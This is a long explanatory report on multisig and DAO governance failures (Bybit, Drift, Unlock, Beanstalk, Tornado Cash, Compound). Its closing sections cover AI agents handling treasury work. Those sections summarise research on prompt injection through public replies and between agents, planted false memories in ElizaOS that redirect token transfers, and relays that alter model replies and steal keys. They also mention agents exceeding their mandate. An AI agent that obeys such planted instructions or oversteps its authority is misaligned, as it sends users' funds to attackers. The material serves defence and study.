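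According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), the Bybit attackers seem to have taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to add a script to Safe's software. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* quotes the investigators, who had so far found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the script sent a different transaction to the signer's device, then restored the original once the device had signed. Safe's web page worked normally for everyone else.

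| | On the web page | In the message they signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | The attackers' contract |
| ETH sent | The amount of the transfer | 0 |
| Calldata | Probably none | A call to a function named `transfer` |
| Type of call | Ordinary call | Delegatecall |
| Effect | Bybit moves its own ETH | The multisig gets new code |

Rivas and colleagues inferred from the script what the page showed, and they don't know which signing devices Bybit used. When they reproduced the transaction on a device that displays the message's fields, the calldata was still unreadable.

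The attackers' function had the same name and argument types as an ordinary token transfer, so its calldata also began with a9059cbb. A signer who used the checks for payment (a) would have found the expected function but the wrong destination and type of call. The delegatecall might not have seemed suspicious either, because Bybit had used one for a legitimate token transfer on 14 January.

Safe's server could have detected the swap after the first signature. If Rivas and colleagues are right, the server then held the original transaction with a signature for a different one. A computer can find such a mismatch immediately, and Safe added a check for it after the attack.

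### What Drift's signers approved

Drift was a large exchange on Solana. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could hand control of the exchange to a new administrator, with no delay.

Drift (2026) describes how the attackers, posing as a trading firm, approached Drift contributors at a conference in autumn 2025, met them repeatedly over the next six months and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They also shared software that became important when investigators tried to explain the theft.

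A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about a minute if nobody submits it. A feature called a durable nonce removes this limit so that people can sign offline or submit a transaction later. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), by a security firm, uses blockchain records and Drift's statements to reconstruct how the attackers used it:

- On 23 March, four durable nonce accounts appeared, two of them linked to council members. BlockSec takes this to mean that at least two members had already signed something for the attackers.
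- On 27 March, Drift moved the council to a new multisig after a change of members, which made those approvals useless.
- By 30 March, the attackers seem to have had enough approvals for the new multisig.
- On 1 April, they submitted two signed transactions. One created a proposal to change the administrator and approved it. The other added the second approval and executed the proposal.

The attackers then deliberately did something like proposal (b). They made a nearly worthless token acceptable as collateral, set its price with an oracle they controlled, raised the withdrawal limits and borrowed real assets against it. The withdrawals took about 12 minutes according to BlockSec, or under two minutes according to Rekt's *Drift Protocol*.

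BlockSec and Rekt both put the loss at about $285.3 million, while a later list from Drift totals $295.7 million. Almost all of the difference is 125,000 SOL, worth $10.4 million, that Rekt's list omits.

### Deceived signers or infected devices

Accounts differ on how the attackers got the approvals. BlockSec writes that the signers' keys were safe and blames phishing or misleading requests. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) similarly describes transactions that looked routine. Drift's account of the fake trading firm raises the possibility of malware. One contributor may have infected a computer by copying the fake firm's code, and another installed an app that the fake firm presented as its wallet. Drift called these findings preliminary. In June, Drift reported that the forensic firm Mandiant had attributed the attack to a North Korean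 group, but did not explain how the group had obtained the signatures.

Both explanations could be true. *Why the Drift Protocol Hack Changes Everything About Web3 Security* (Collins, 2026) reports that all the signers kept their keys on offline devices. Malware on a laptop could therefore have changed what a signer read, but the signer would still have had to approve the transaction on the device. *Inside the Drift Exploit* (Choudhury, 2026) suggests that the malware helped the attackers reach the signers, who then approved misdescribed transactions.

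Sources also disagree about the details of the council's move. Quiver Crypto's *Drift Protocol Exploit* dates it to 26 March instead of 27 March, which makes little difference. The disagreement over the approval threshold matters more. Rekt reports that the move replaced four of the five signers and lowered the threshold from three to two, but BlockSec treats two approvals as already enough before the move. If Rekt is right, the move reduced the number of people the attackers had to deceive.

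Collins lists the thefts from WazirX and Radiant Capital, both in 2024, as earlier examples of signers approving transactions they couldn't properly check.

### Why more signers may not help

Suppose each signer of the example's 3-of-5 multisig has a 10 per cent chance of missing a bad action. If all five check independently, and those who notice the problem refuse to sign but don't warn the others, the action passes when at least three miss it:

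```
exactly three miss it:   10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
exactly four miss it:     5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9  = 0.00045
all five miss it:             0.1⁵        = 0.00001
total                                     ≈ 0.0086, or 0.9%
```

If all five rely on one display that misleads them 10 per cent of the time, the action passes 10 per cent of the time, and if the display always misleads them, the action always passes. Bybit was close to the second case because all its signers used the compromised Safe page, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out.

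Real signers are probably somewhere in between. Let *d* be the chance that a shared display deceives everyone, and let *i* be the chance that a bad action passes when the signers check independently. Then:

```
chance that a bad action passes = d + (1 − d) × i
```

| Multisig | Independent checks | 1% chance that the display deceives everyone | Display always deceives everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
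| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 9.1% | 100% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 100% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 100% |

Moving from 2-of-5 to 3-of-5 still reduces the risk a lot. After that, most of the remaining risk comes from the shared display, and adding more signers cannot bring the risk below 1 per cent.

### An AI agent's summary as a shared display

Suppose the example's agent proposes payment (a) with a note saying that the payment is for the contractor's March invoice of 250,000 USDC. If the signers approve the payment because of the note, they are all relying on one source, even if they use five different computers. The same is true if they all ask the same AI model to explain the calldata.

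It doesn't take many such signers to undo the benefit of a 3-of-5 multisig. Suppose the note hides a problem, some signers trust it completely, and the rest check independently as before, without warning the others:

| Signers who rely on the note | Chance that the bad payment passes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| One | 5.2% |
| Two | 27.1% |
| Three or more | 100% |

Comparing the web page with the device could have exposed the swap at Bybit, but it wouldn't expose a false address the agent had copied from a forged invoice. Signers should look up the recipient and amount in the DAO's own records before they read the agent's note. If they read the note first, they may look only for evidence that it is right.

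### How closely people check

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily automation bias. Collins makes a related argument about signing devices, where checking a complex transaction can mean comparing 20 pages of hexadecimal. Collins claims that nobody does this in practice, but gives no measurements and is promoting a standard that would make the task easier, so this is informed opinion rather than evidence of how often people check. Rivas and colleagues also think signers are highly likely to approve data they can't read, and conclude that Bybit's signers did so.

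The Bybit and Drift attacks can't be used to estimate how often signers approve bad requests, because both attacks succeeded and the number of bad requests that signers elsewhere refused is unknown. Moonwell's faulty price contract is closer to the case of an AI agent, because human reviewers approved it after one AI system had worked on the code and another had commented on it. The reviewers may have missed the error because they trusted the AI systems too much, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

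A DAO can't tell from its normal records whether its signers are checking requests. If the agent makes 40 requests a day and one in 5,000 is wrong, a bad request arrives about every 125 days. A signer who approves everything without looking would be right 99.98 per cent of the time.

The DAO could test its signers by planting errors. Once a month, someone could add a payment that goes to a different address from the one on the invoice. If the DAO controls that address, it won't lose the money even if three signers approve the payment. The DAO should record how many errors each signer misses and whether signers miss the same ones.

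Such tests can reveal careless signing but can't show that a multisig is as safe as the independent calculation suggests. If the signers stop all 12 planted payments in a year, they could still be approving as many as 22 per cent of such payments, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.9 per cent would take about 350 tests without a failure, or 29 years at one a month.

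### Would an independent hash check have worked?

At Bybit, an independent hash check would probably have worked if the signer had done it on another computer. The attackers controlled Safe's web page, so nobody could trust an "expected hash" displayed there. A second computer fetching the transaction from Safe's server would have received the original, whose hash would not have matched the one on the signer's device. The first signer might have had to enter the intended transfer by hand.

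Whether comparing hashes would have helped the signers at Drift depends on how the attackers deceived them. If malware swapped one transaction for another, a comparison on a clean computer could have revealed the swap. But if someone sent the signers a harmful transaction and described it as routine, the hashes would have matched, because the device would have been signing the transaction they received. The signers could then have discovered the deception only by reading the transaction's contents.

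Drift's signers also faced a practical obstacle. Collins wrote in April 2026 that Solana had no equivalent of the proposed Ethereum standard for displaying a short hash on the device. QuillAudits makes a hash-checking tool, and its *Multisig hack timeline* lists Solana as outside the tool's scope.

### Would clear signing have worked?

Bybit's signers would have had a much better chance of catching the attack if their devices had displayed "replace this multisig's code". But a device needs a descriptor to translate a contract call into plain language, and no honest developer would have written one for the attackers' contract. Realistically, the best result would have been a warning that the device couldn't interpret the call. A device that relied only on the four bytes that identify the function could have made things worse by displaying the call as a transfer of zero tokens.

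For Drift, clear signing looks better than a hash check because it could have helped against both malware and a misleading request. A signer who reads "give control of the exchange to this address" can judge the request without knowing how it arrived. But the signing device must produce the description itself, since malware could change a description shown on the laptop.

One of Drift's two transactions would still have been hard to describe. It approved and executed a proposal whose contents were in the other transaction. The attackers didn't submit either transaction until 1 April, so when the council member signed, the proposal was not yet on the blockchain for a wallet to look up.

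Choudhury recommends reviewing each proposal through a separate interface that decodes and simulates it, a service that Choudhury's company sells. In this case, the interface might have had no proposal to display. A simple rule against approving proposals they can't open would have been enough for that signer.

### Would expiring approvals have worked?

An expiry time on approvals would not have protected Bybit, because the attackers could submit the transaction as soon as they had the third signature. It would have been more useful at Drift. If approvals there had expired after a minute, the attackers would have had to get both signatures almost simultaneously or put the proposal on the blockchain with only one. In the second case, other council members could have seen an unexpected proposal to change the administrator.

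Making approvals expire can greatly reduce the risk from repeated attacks. Suppose attackers send each signer of a 3-of-5 multisig a misleading request once a week for ten weeks. Every request hides the same transaction and has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. If approvals never expire, the attackers have about a 77 per cent chance of collecting the three they need. If each week's approvals expire before the next attempt, that chance falls to about 8 per cent over the ten weeks.

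Attackers who can deceive the same people whenever they need to can replace lost approvals without relying on luck. When Drift changed its multisig, the attackers lost the approvals they had collected, just as they would have if the approvals had expired, but they apparently had what they needed again within three days.

Safe signatures don't expire, and an optional expiry date wouldn't stop an attacker, who would leave it out of the malicious transaction. The example DAO gets some of the protection of an expiry date by signing only for the next nonce. At 40 transactions a day, such a signature lasts about 36 minutes on average, but on a quiet multisig it could stay valid for weeks.

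Drift's plans for reopening combine several of these measures. Signers must use dedicated devices and verify each transaction outside the main signing interface, and they can no longer use durable nonces. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) adds quarterly security sessions.

A DAO can also limit what a mistaken signature can do. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler contract that sent ETH and tokens but couldn't make delegatecalls. The attackers might still have tricked the signers into approving one transfer to the wrong address, but they couldn't have used that approval to replace the multisig's code. c4lvin (2026) points out in *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* that one transaction on Drift could add a new token, choose its price source, give it the maximum value as collateral and remove the withdrawal limits. A fixed cap on the collateral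 value of new tokens would have made the fake token less useful to the attackers, even after two signers had given them control.

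## Do waiting periods stop bad actions?

The signers at Bybit and Drift approved transactions that could execute immediately, so nobody had time to correct their mistake. Other groups had a waiting period when a harmful or disputed proposal came up, with mixed results. In one case, the waiting period ended before the attacker had any votes.

### Unlock Protocol, November 2026

Unlock Protocol sells memberships and tickets through smart contracts, and a DAO on the Base network governs it. On 19 November 2026, someone submitted a proposal called the "Unlock Protocol AI Integration & Automation Initiative", which promised AI tools for governance and administration. According to Coin Insider's *Unlock Protocol Warns Base Users to Revoke Approvals*, the DAO's voting page showed that the proposal contained three calls to `transferOwnership`, each naming the submitter as the new owner. The proposal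 passed with 60.8 per cent of the vote, about 12.79 million to 8.25 million. Coin Insider gives no indication that an AI system wrote it.

Coin Insider cautions that nobody independent had checked the displayed calls against the transaction data. The display labels all three calls as going to the DAO's token contract, UPToken, which looks odd. In standard ownership code, the first transfer takes effect at once, so the timelock would no longer own the contract when it attempted the second transfer. That call would fail, and the timelock would undo the whole batch. Either the calls went to more than one contract, or UPToken handles ownership differently, or the proposal could never have executed.

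The dates fit settings Unlock DAO had adopted in an earlier vote: a four-day wait before voting opens, six days of voting and two days in the timelock.

| Date | What happened | What opponents could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Someone submitted the proposal | Persuade holders to delegate more voting power to them |
| 23 November | Voting opened | Vote with the power they already had |
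| 29 November | The proposal passed | Withdraw their money, or cancel if anyone had that power |
| 1 December | The timelock ended | Hope that nobody executed it |

Opponents who wanted more votes had only the first four days to get them, because the Governor fixed everyone's voting power on 23 November.

People clearly noticed the AI proposal before the vote ended. Unlock DAO's *Governance overview* listed three proposals from April that drew between 1.6 and 3.3 million votes each, with none against. Opponents of the AI proposal cast more than twice that many votes and still lost by about 4.5 million. The same overview listed one delegate with 370 million votes, more than a third of the billion tokens that Unlock Protocol planned to create on Base, and another with 19 million. Either delegate could have defeated the proposal alone if they still had those votes in November and hadn't used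 them.

The overview identifies these delegates only by address. According to Unlock Protocol's older documentation, the company behind the software pledged not to vote with its tokens while it owned a majority of all tokens. If the company is the largest delegate, which is unconfirmed, this pledge, meant to limit the founders' power, may have helped a stranger win the vote.

Once the proposal had passed, the DAO couldn't stop it with another vote, because that would have taken 12 days and only two were left before the proposal could execute. The DAO had planned to use OpenZeppelin's contracts unmodified, so unless it had also appointed a guardian, all users could do was withdraw their money.

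According to Basis Desk's *Unlock Protocol Issues Security Notice on Base* (2026), a developer added a banner to Unlock's web application on Sunday, 29 November, to tell people who run Locks to withdraw their funds, and members to cancel the standing approvals that let Locks charge them. Coin Insider gives the deadline as 30 November. Many members had little reason to open the website that weekend, since their subscriptions renewed automatically.

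What happened next is unclear. On 1 December, Basis Desk, whose AI-generated reports have a human editor, mentioned neither an execution nor a cancellation and said Unlock hadn't yet published a post-mortem. Coin Insider knew of no confirmed theft from users. Unlock's earlier contracts on Ethereum had a seven-day timelock, which would have given users until 6 December.

### Beanstalk's one-day wait

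Beanstalk issued a stablecoin on Ethereum and gave votes to people who deposited assets. An ordinary proposal took about a week, but a fast path called `emergencyCommit` could execute one immediately if it was at least a day old and two thirds of all voting power supported it.

On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal that would hand over Beanstalk's assets. A day later the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. In that transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money, received more than two thirds of the votes, executed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million.

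Beanstalk's one-day wait did little good because it came before the votes. Until the last transaction, the proposal had almost no support, and anyone who checked only the vote count would have thought it was harmless. If the wait had started after approval, depositors would have known the proposal was going to execute, and the developers would have had a day to respond.

Basis Desk's *DeFi Governance Attacks Explained* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to count votes from balances recorded in an earlier block. This makes flash loans useless, because the borrower has to return the tokens before the vote opens. An attacker can still buy tokens or borrow them for longer, but this costs more and gives others a chance to notice.

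### A payload that changed after the vote

Tornado Cash, a service that hides where ETH came from, waited two days after each successful vote before executing the proposal. In May 2023, voters approved a proposal at an address whose code could still change during that delay.

Its governance contract doesn't store a list of calls. A proposal is the address of another contract, and if voters approve it, the governance contract runs that contract's code through delegatecall. The attack took four steps:

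1. The attacker deployed a proposal contract and claimed that it repeated the logic of an earlier, legitimate proposal. It also had an extra function that could delete it.
2. Voters approved it.
3. The attacker deleted the contract and put different code at the same address.
4. The governance contract ran the new code, which gave the attacker 1.2 million votes. All legitimate voters together had about 700,000.

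To reuse the address, the attacker also deleted and recreated the contract that had created it. This restarted the count that determines new addresses, as in the Wintermute case.

The attacker now controlled the DAO and sold some of its tokens, but within a week proposed giving up the extra votes. The proposal passed. Users' deposits in the main pools were safe throughout because the governance contract had no power over them, which supports setting limits in code.

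Someone reading the code during the vote could have spotted the extra function. A longer delay after the vote would have helped only if somebody had compared the code at the address with the code that voters approved, and a reader who trusted the approved version had no reason to check again. A contract can make this comparison automatically by storing a hash of the code when the proposal is submitted and blocking execution if the code has changed. Ethereum has since restricted contract deletion, which prevents this exact trick, but developers can still replace the code behind an upgradeable contract.

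### Compound's Proposal 289

In July 2024, Compound's token holders voted to send 499,000 COMP, worth $25 million, from the treasury to a multisig controlled by a third party. According to ETH Daily's *Compound Governance Attack*, the proposal passed with 51 per cent of the vote and came from Humpy, the leader of a group called the Golden Boys. The count was roughly 682,000 to 634,000. OpenZeppelin, Compound's security adviser, had already warned members about an earlier version.

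Anyone could understand the proposal without decoding it, but Humpy's side had bought enough tokens to win the vote. Compound's contracts then held the transfer for two days, but opponents couldn't cancel it as long as its submitter kept enough voting power. They negotiated instead. Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal, and Compound's contributors offered a plan to share 30 per cent of the protocol's reserves with people who staked COMP.

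The delay kept $25 million in the treasury. Without it, the money would have left before any talks began. But Humpy bargained for something in return. Compound later gave a community multisig the power to cancel proposals, the guardian role it voted to extend in February 2026. If opponents had held that power in 2024, they could have cancelled the transfer without an agreement, but doing so would have overruled a majority of the votes cast.

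Whether that would have been right depends on whether you consider Proposal 289 an attack, and such disputes are common. Protos' *DeFi drama* describes investors known as "RFV raiders", who buy large voting positions to redistribute a DAO's assets. At Gnosis, voters rejected one proposal to pay treasury money to token holders and later approved a simpler version that Gnosis's founders had helped write. At ENS, critics said a plan to transfer the treasury to the ENS Foundation was an attempt to steal it, while supporters said the DAO was making too many small decisions. A guardian whose mandate covers only fraud could not block any of these votes.

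### Takeovers of half-closed projects

Many DAOs' votes are cheap to buy, unlike Compound's. In March 2026, an attacker tried to take over the lending markets that Moonwell had run on Moonriver, a smaller network. Moonwell had closed these markets on 29 January, according to MPost's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026). The governance token, MFAM, was almost worthless. BingX's *Attacker Spends $1,808 to Table Moonwell Governance Proposal Seeking Full Control* reports that the attacker bought 40 million MFAM, submitted a proposal called "Protocol Recovery Admin Migration" and voted it past the quorum.

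MEXC's *Moonwell is battling a governance attack* (2026) put the amount at stake at about $1.08 million, roughly 600 times what the attacker had paid. Blockful, a firm that researches attacks on DAOs, publicly called the proposal an attack the day after it was submitted. Blockful had found that the contract that bought the tokens also contained code for draining the markets. Three days after the submission, MEXC described Moonwell as still fighting the takeover.

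A similar attack on the blockchain Neutron did succeed. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the attacker spent $20,200 on tokens after the chain went into maintenance mode. A vote then gave the attacker control of two applications that held $9.5 million. The attacker moved $1.8 million to Ethereum before operators halted Neutron and then the connected Cosmos Hub network. The Hub stayed halted for about a day, and its operators moved 1.73 million of its ATOM tokens from the attacker's wallet to a multisig.

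These attacks also suggest that some users won't leave even after a long warning. Users of both projects had weeks or months of notice that the service was ending, far longer than any timelock in this section, yet more than $1 million remained in one and $9.5 million in the other. Some of the money on Moonwell may have been collateral that borrowers couldn't withdraw until they repaid their loans. Even so, a DAO should expect many users to miss a warning that lasts two days, especially if it appears on a weekend.

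### A change that operators stopped in time

The XRP Ledger, another blockchain, has a different kind of waiting period. Its operators vote on changes to the network's software, and a change takes effect only if support among a set of trusted operators stays above 80 per cent for two weeks. These operators can withdraw their support at any time during that period.

*XRPL operators abort on-chain lending at the eleventh hour* (Wise, 2026) reports that on 1 December the company Ripple and other operators withdrew their votes for a change that would have added lending. A notice posted on behalf of the operators gave "verification findings" as the reason but did not describe them, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problem was. The launch moved to 2027.

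Under this rule, voters who find a flaw can stop the change without a guardian by withdrawing their approval. A member of the example DAO who supported (b) and found the wrong decimals an hour after voting closed couldn't do that. A DAO could copy the XRP Ledger's rule, but supporters would have to stay available until the action executes. The rule also wouldn't stop a hostile voter with enough tokens, such as the attacker on Moonriver, who would never withdraw approval.

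### What Compound's delay cost in 2021

On 30 September 2021, an approved upgrade to Compound began paying some users far too many COMP tokens as rewards. The new code used `>` where it needed `>=`. The code had been public for about a week while the proposal went through voting and the timelock, and nobody caught the error.

Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, explained that no administrator could switch off the payments and that any fix had to go through a seven-day governance process. The faulty code could pay out about 280,000 COMP, worth more than $80 million. On 3 October someone called a function, open to any account, that topped up the reward contract from a reserve and put another 202,000 COMP at risk, worth about $68 million. Some recipients returned tokens voluntarily, but the fix took more than a week to go live. Moonwell also had to wait for governance in 2026, when it took five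 days to correct its cbETH price.

Nobody caught the mistake during the waiting period, and the same required wait then delayed the correction. Supporters of delay recommend letting protective actions skip the wait, which would have allowed a faster correction but would not have helped anyone catch the mistake.

An invented example shows how the costs and benefits compare. Suppose that, once every four years, the example DAO approves a proposal that would lose $2 million, and that people who watch the timelock stop half of these. The delay then saves $250,000 a year on average. Suppose also that the DAO needs an urgent repair every two years and loses $100,000 for each day it waits:

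```
saved by the timelock:            1/4 × $2,000,000 × 1/2  = $250,000 a year
cost of 2 days in the timelock:   1/2 × $100,000 × 2      = $100,000 a year
cost of all 10 days of governance: 1/2 × $100,000 × 10    = $500,000 a year
```

On these figures, the two-day timelock is worth having. But if every repair has to go through the full ten days, the total cost is twice what the timelock saves. Most of that cost would disappear if a guardian could pause the market. If nobody watches the timelock, it saves nothing and still costs $100,000 a year.

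A public waiting period also makes repairs riskier, because anyone who reads a proposal to fix a flaw can learn where the flaw is days before the fix takes effect. Arbitrum's Security Council avoided this in May by repairing its timelock without a vote.

### If AI agents write proposals and watch the queue

In spring 2026, the voting page for Unlock's DAO showed 90 proposals in total. The example's agent makes 40 requests a day, so it would produce that many in less than three days if each request became a proposal. Proposal thresholds don't prevent this, because submitters only have to hold the required tokens, not spend them. Unlock's threshold was 50,000 tokens, and the same 50,000 could support any number of proposals.

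Suppose the DAO's reviewers can read ten payloads a week. They can read all of them if members submit five, but under 4 per cent if agents submit 280. If an attacker adds a malicious proposal to those 280, there is a good chance that nobody will open it. The attacker could also use an AI agent to submit the other proposals.

Sorting proposals by payload helps a lot. If 2 per cent of the 280 weekly proposals transfer ownership, grant a role, upgrade code or change a price source, reviewers can read all five or six of them. Unlock's proposal would have been near the top of the list despite its title. Compound's older voting contract allowed each account only one live proposal at a time. This slows a flood of proposals from one agent, although an attacker could divide tokens among several accounts.

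AI agents that watch the queue would make reading proposals much cheaper. Cai and colleagues report a cost of eight cents per proposal, so checking all 90 of Unlock's would have cost about $7, though somebody would have to adapt their software for Base. A DAO as small as Unlock's has the most to gain. Its treasury held about $63,600 in June, according to Unlock DAO's *Unlock Protocol DAO Budget for Q3–Q4 2026* (2026), and the three contributors it paid worked on communications, marketing and finance. A human reviewer who charged $2,000 a month would cost more than a third of that treasury every year. The same annual fee would be less than a hundredth of a per cent of ENS's treasury, which was about $350 million by Protos' figures.

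A watcher would have helped more in some of the cases above than in others. It would easily have found the ownership transfers at Unlock. At Tornado Cash it would have needed to notice the deletion function, or check the code again just before execution. At Beanstalk it would have had a day to warn people about a proposal with hardly any votes, and an agent would keep checking a proposal even if it looked likely to fail. But Compound's members already knew what Proposal 289 would do, and another warning wouldn't have given them the power to stop it.

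If the watcher could cancel proposals itself and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 40 requests a day, it would cancel a legitimate one every two and a half days. It could instead extend the wait, for instance by two days and only once per proposal, to give the guardian time to review it. A false alarm would then delay a legitimate proposal by two days. Protective actions would need an exemption, or an attacker could trigger an alarm to delay a repair.

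Attackers can also use agents to watch every queue. Such an agent could recognise a security fix within seconds and try to exploit the flaw before the fix executes. A two-day wait gave attackers a modest head start when they had to read the code themselves, but with agents it could give them ample time. Faster reading by both attackers and defenders strengthens the case for letting urgent fixes skip the queue and keeping everything else in it.

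### What separated the outcomes

A waiting period helps only if someone has a reason to review the pending action. Compound's adviser was paid to do so, and the XRP Ledger's operators included a company with its own staff. Blockful found the risk to ENS at its own expense, before anyone had attacked. It later asked ENS DAO for payment, estimating that it had helped prevent a possible loss of about $150 million. Few small DAOs can expect outsiders to do this work at their own expense. Paying reviewers doesn't guarantee success either, since professional developers read Compound's faulty upgrade in 2021 and missed a one-character error.

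The payload also has to be readable and stay the same until it executes. Unlock's calls were short and public, which probably explains why so many people voted against them. At Tornado Cash, the readable version disappeared after the vote.

Opponents of the Unlock proposal noticed it but still lost the vote, and Compound's opponents gained only a chance to negotiate. In both cases, nobody had the power to cancel the proposal. ENS DAO set up its veto contract before any attack for the same reason. For a DAO that already has a timelock, appointing a guardian is likely to do more good than adding days to the wait. The evidence is thin, because a guardian who quietly cancels a bad proposal rarely makes the news, and the failures below are better known than any successes.

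| Case | Length of wait | Did anyone notice? | Could anyone act? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, 2022 | 1 day before the decisive votes, none after | Not in time | Not after the votes arrived | Loss of about $182 million |
| Tornado Cash, 2023 | 2 days after the vote | Not in time | No guardian | Attacker took control of the DAO, then gave it back |
| Compound's faulty upgrade, 2021 | 2 days after the vote | No | Its submitter could have cancelled it | Overpayment of COMP rewards |
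| Compound's repair, 2021 | About 7 days, including the vote | Yes | No one could pause the payments | Another $68 million exposed during the wait |
| Compound's Proposal 289, 2024 | 2 days after the vote | Yes | Only its submitter could cancel | Cancelled after a settlement |
| Unlock, 2026 | 2 days after the vote | Yes, during the vote | Users could withdraw; no known guardian | Unconfirmed on 1 December |
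| XRP Ledger, 2026 | 2 weeks of continuous support | Yes | Operators could withdraw their votes | Change postponed to 2027 |

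## Can an AI system be trusted to propose or to review?

A small DAO that can't pay people to watch its queue could have an AI system read each payload for a few cents. But an AI system may also have written the payload, and either system can make a mistake, be manipulated by an outsider, or go beyond what anyone authorised. A good record of avoiding one of these failures is weak evidence that a system will avoid the other two.

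Honest mistakes can happen without an attacker, as with Moonwell's missing multiplication or Lobstar Wilde's forgotten balance. If the work stays similar, past mistakes give some idea of how many to expect. They don't help much in predicting manipulation, because an attacker looks for an input that works. An agent that has paid 5,000 genuine invoices correctly may still pay the first convincing forgery. Ordinary tests can also miss an agent that exceeds its mandate, because it may understand the task perfectly and still take a step nobody allowed.

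### Taking another bot's output as an order

A language model receives both its instructions and the data it works on as text, and nothing in the text reliably separates the two. In May 2026, a breach at Bankr, a service that lets people trade crypto by instructing an AI agent, affected 14 wallets. Estimates of the loss differ. Analysts attributed the breach to one bot treating another bot's output as an instruction.

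*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) makes that explanation plausible. It tested 18 language models with malicious instructions sent through different channels, and some models that refused an instruction planted in a document obeyed it when it came from another agent. A DAO whose agents pass work to each other should therefore be as suspicious of a message from its own invoice-reading agent as of the invoice itself.

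In the Princeton-led study *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried simple manipulation on ElizaOS, a popular framework for crypto agents. They connected an agent to a wallet and an account on X, then asked it in a public reply to send 0.001 ETH. The agent paid, first on a test network and then with real ETH. The team stopped this attack by marking all outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

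### Planted memories

That defence failed when the false text was already in the agent's memory. ElizaOS stored its conversations with all users, on all platforms, in one history, which it consulted for later tasks. Patlan and colleagues planted a false record through the chat service Discord. When somebody later asked the agent on X to transfer tokens, it sent them to the attacker's address. The request on X was genuine, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack.

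To measure the problem, the team built a benchmark with 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks. The tasks covered transfers, trading and DAO work such as submitting proposals and voting. One attack planted an instruction to vote for a particular proposal first, along with a claim that the vote was already approved and needed no confirmation. The team tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without instructions to be careful or to ask for confirmation before any financial transaction.

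Stronger models were better at resisting both false memories and instructions planted in outside data. On the strongest model, planted instructions almost never worked, but false memories still succeeded 55.1 per cent of the time. Asking for confirmation helped least in the environment that included DAO tasks. That environment also had the most manipulative attacks, so the result doesn't show that DAO work is riskier in itself.

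The 55.1 per cent success rate applies once a false memory is in place. An attacker starting without one would succeed less often, because they would first have to get the memory stored. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Additional training worked much better than warnings. Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on examples that included false memories, and the attack success rate fell from 85.1 to 1.7 per cent. However, the test included only 121 attacks, all on single-step tasks, and two successes in 121 are compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent. The training examples also contained the same general kind of attack as the test, and an attacker who knew about the training would try a different kind.

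For payment (a), an attacker's obvious target is the agent's stored record of the contractor's address. If somebody changes it, the agent will put the false address in the calldata and the description, and will repeat it to any signer who asks it to double-check. A list of approved recipients that the agent can't edit would protect against this too.

### Replies altered on the way back

An agent can also receive a different answer from the one its model gave. Many developers reach AI models through a relay, a service that passes requests to several model companies and returns the replies. The relay reads everything in plain text and can change a reply. The agent normally can't detect the change because model companies don't sign their replies.

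*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 428 relays, 28 paid and 400 free. Nine inserted malicious code into the commands they returned, seventeen touched cloud-service credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one spent ETH from a private key the researchers owned. Two used triggers designed to evade detection, so a relay that behaves well during a short trial may still be malicious.

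Nine in 428 is about 2 per cent, but applying that rate to every relay would be wrong. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a blog post about the study, points out that the researchers bought the paid relays on online marketplaces and collected the free ones from public communities, where problems are most likely. Requests can also pass through several relays in a row, so it is hard to tell which one took the ETH.

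A reputable relay is safer, but it isn't immune. In March 2026 somebody released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source relay, that collected credentials and wallets, according to Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

Fu and colleagues also ran 400 malicious samples of altered replies through four programming agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without extra protection, none resisted at any of the four levels of subtlety tested. At the subtler levels, the relay also rewrote the model's explanation to match the changed command. Lists of permitted actions and review by a second AI model helped, but neither restored full control. Both check the reply that arrives but can't compare it with the one the model sent.

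These experiments involved software development, but a relay could attack treasury payments the same way, by replacing the contractor's address in the agent's transfer request. If the agent can sign alone, the money goes to the attacker, but if it can only propose, the false address goes into the signers' queue, where a signer who compares it with the DAO's own records will find it. Many users have already removed the human check. Of 440 programming sessions that Liu and colleagues observed through decoy relays, 401 were running with automatic approval.

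*The Cost of Proxies* reports results for two defences from the relay study. A strict filter on high-risk commands blocked every injected sample and raised false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless ones, but it stopped none of the attacks that kept to its list of permitted destinations. Software that looked for unusual commands caught 89 per cent of injected samples and raised false alarms on 6.7 per cent of harmless ones. At the example agent's 40 requests a day, that would be nearly three false alarms daily.

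The simplest protection is to connect directly to the model company. A DAO should also keep private keys out of anything it sends to a model, because a single exposure to a relay is enough to compromise a key.

### Tokens the model had no permission to spend

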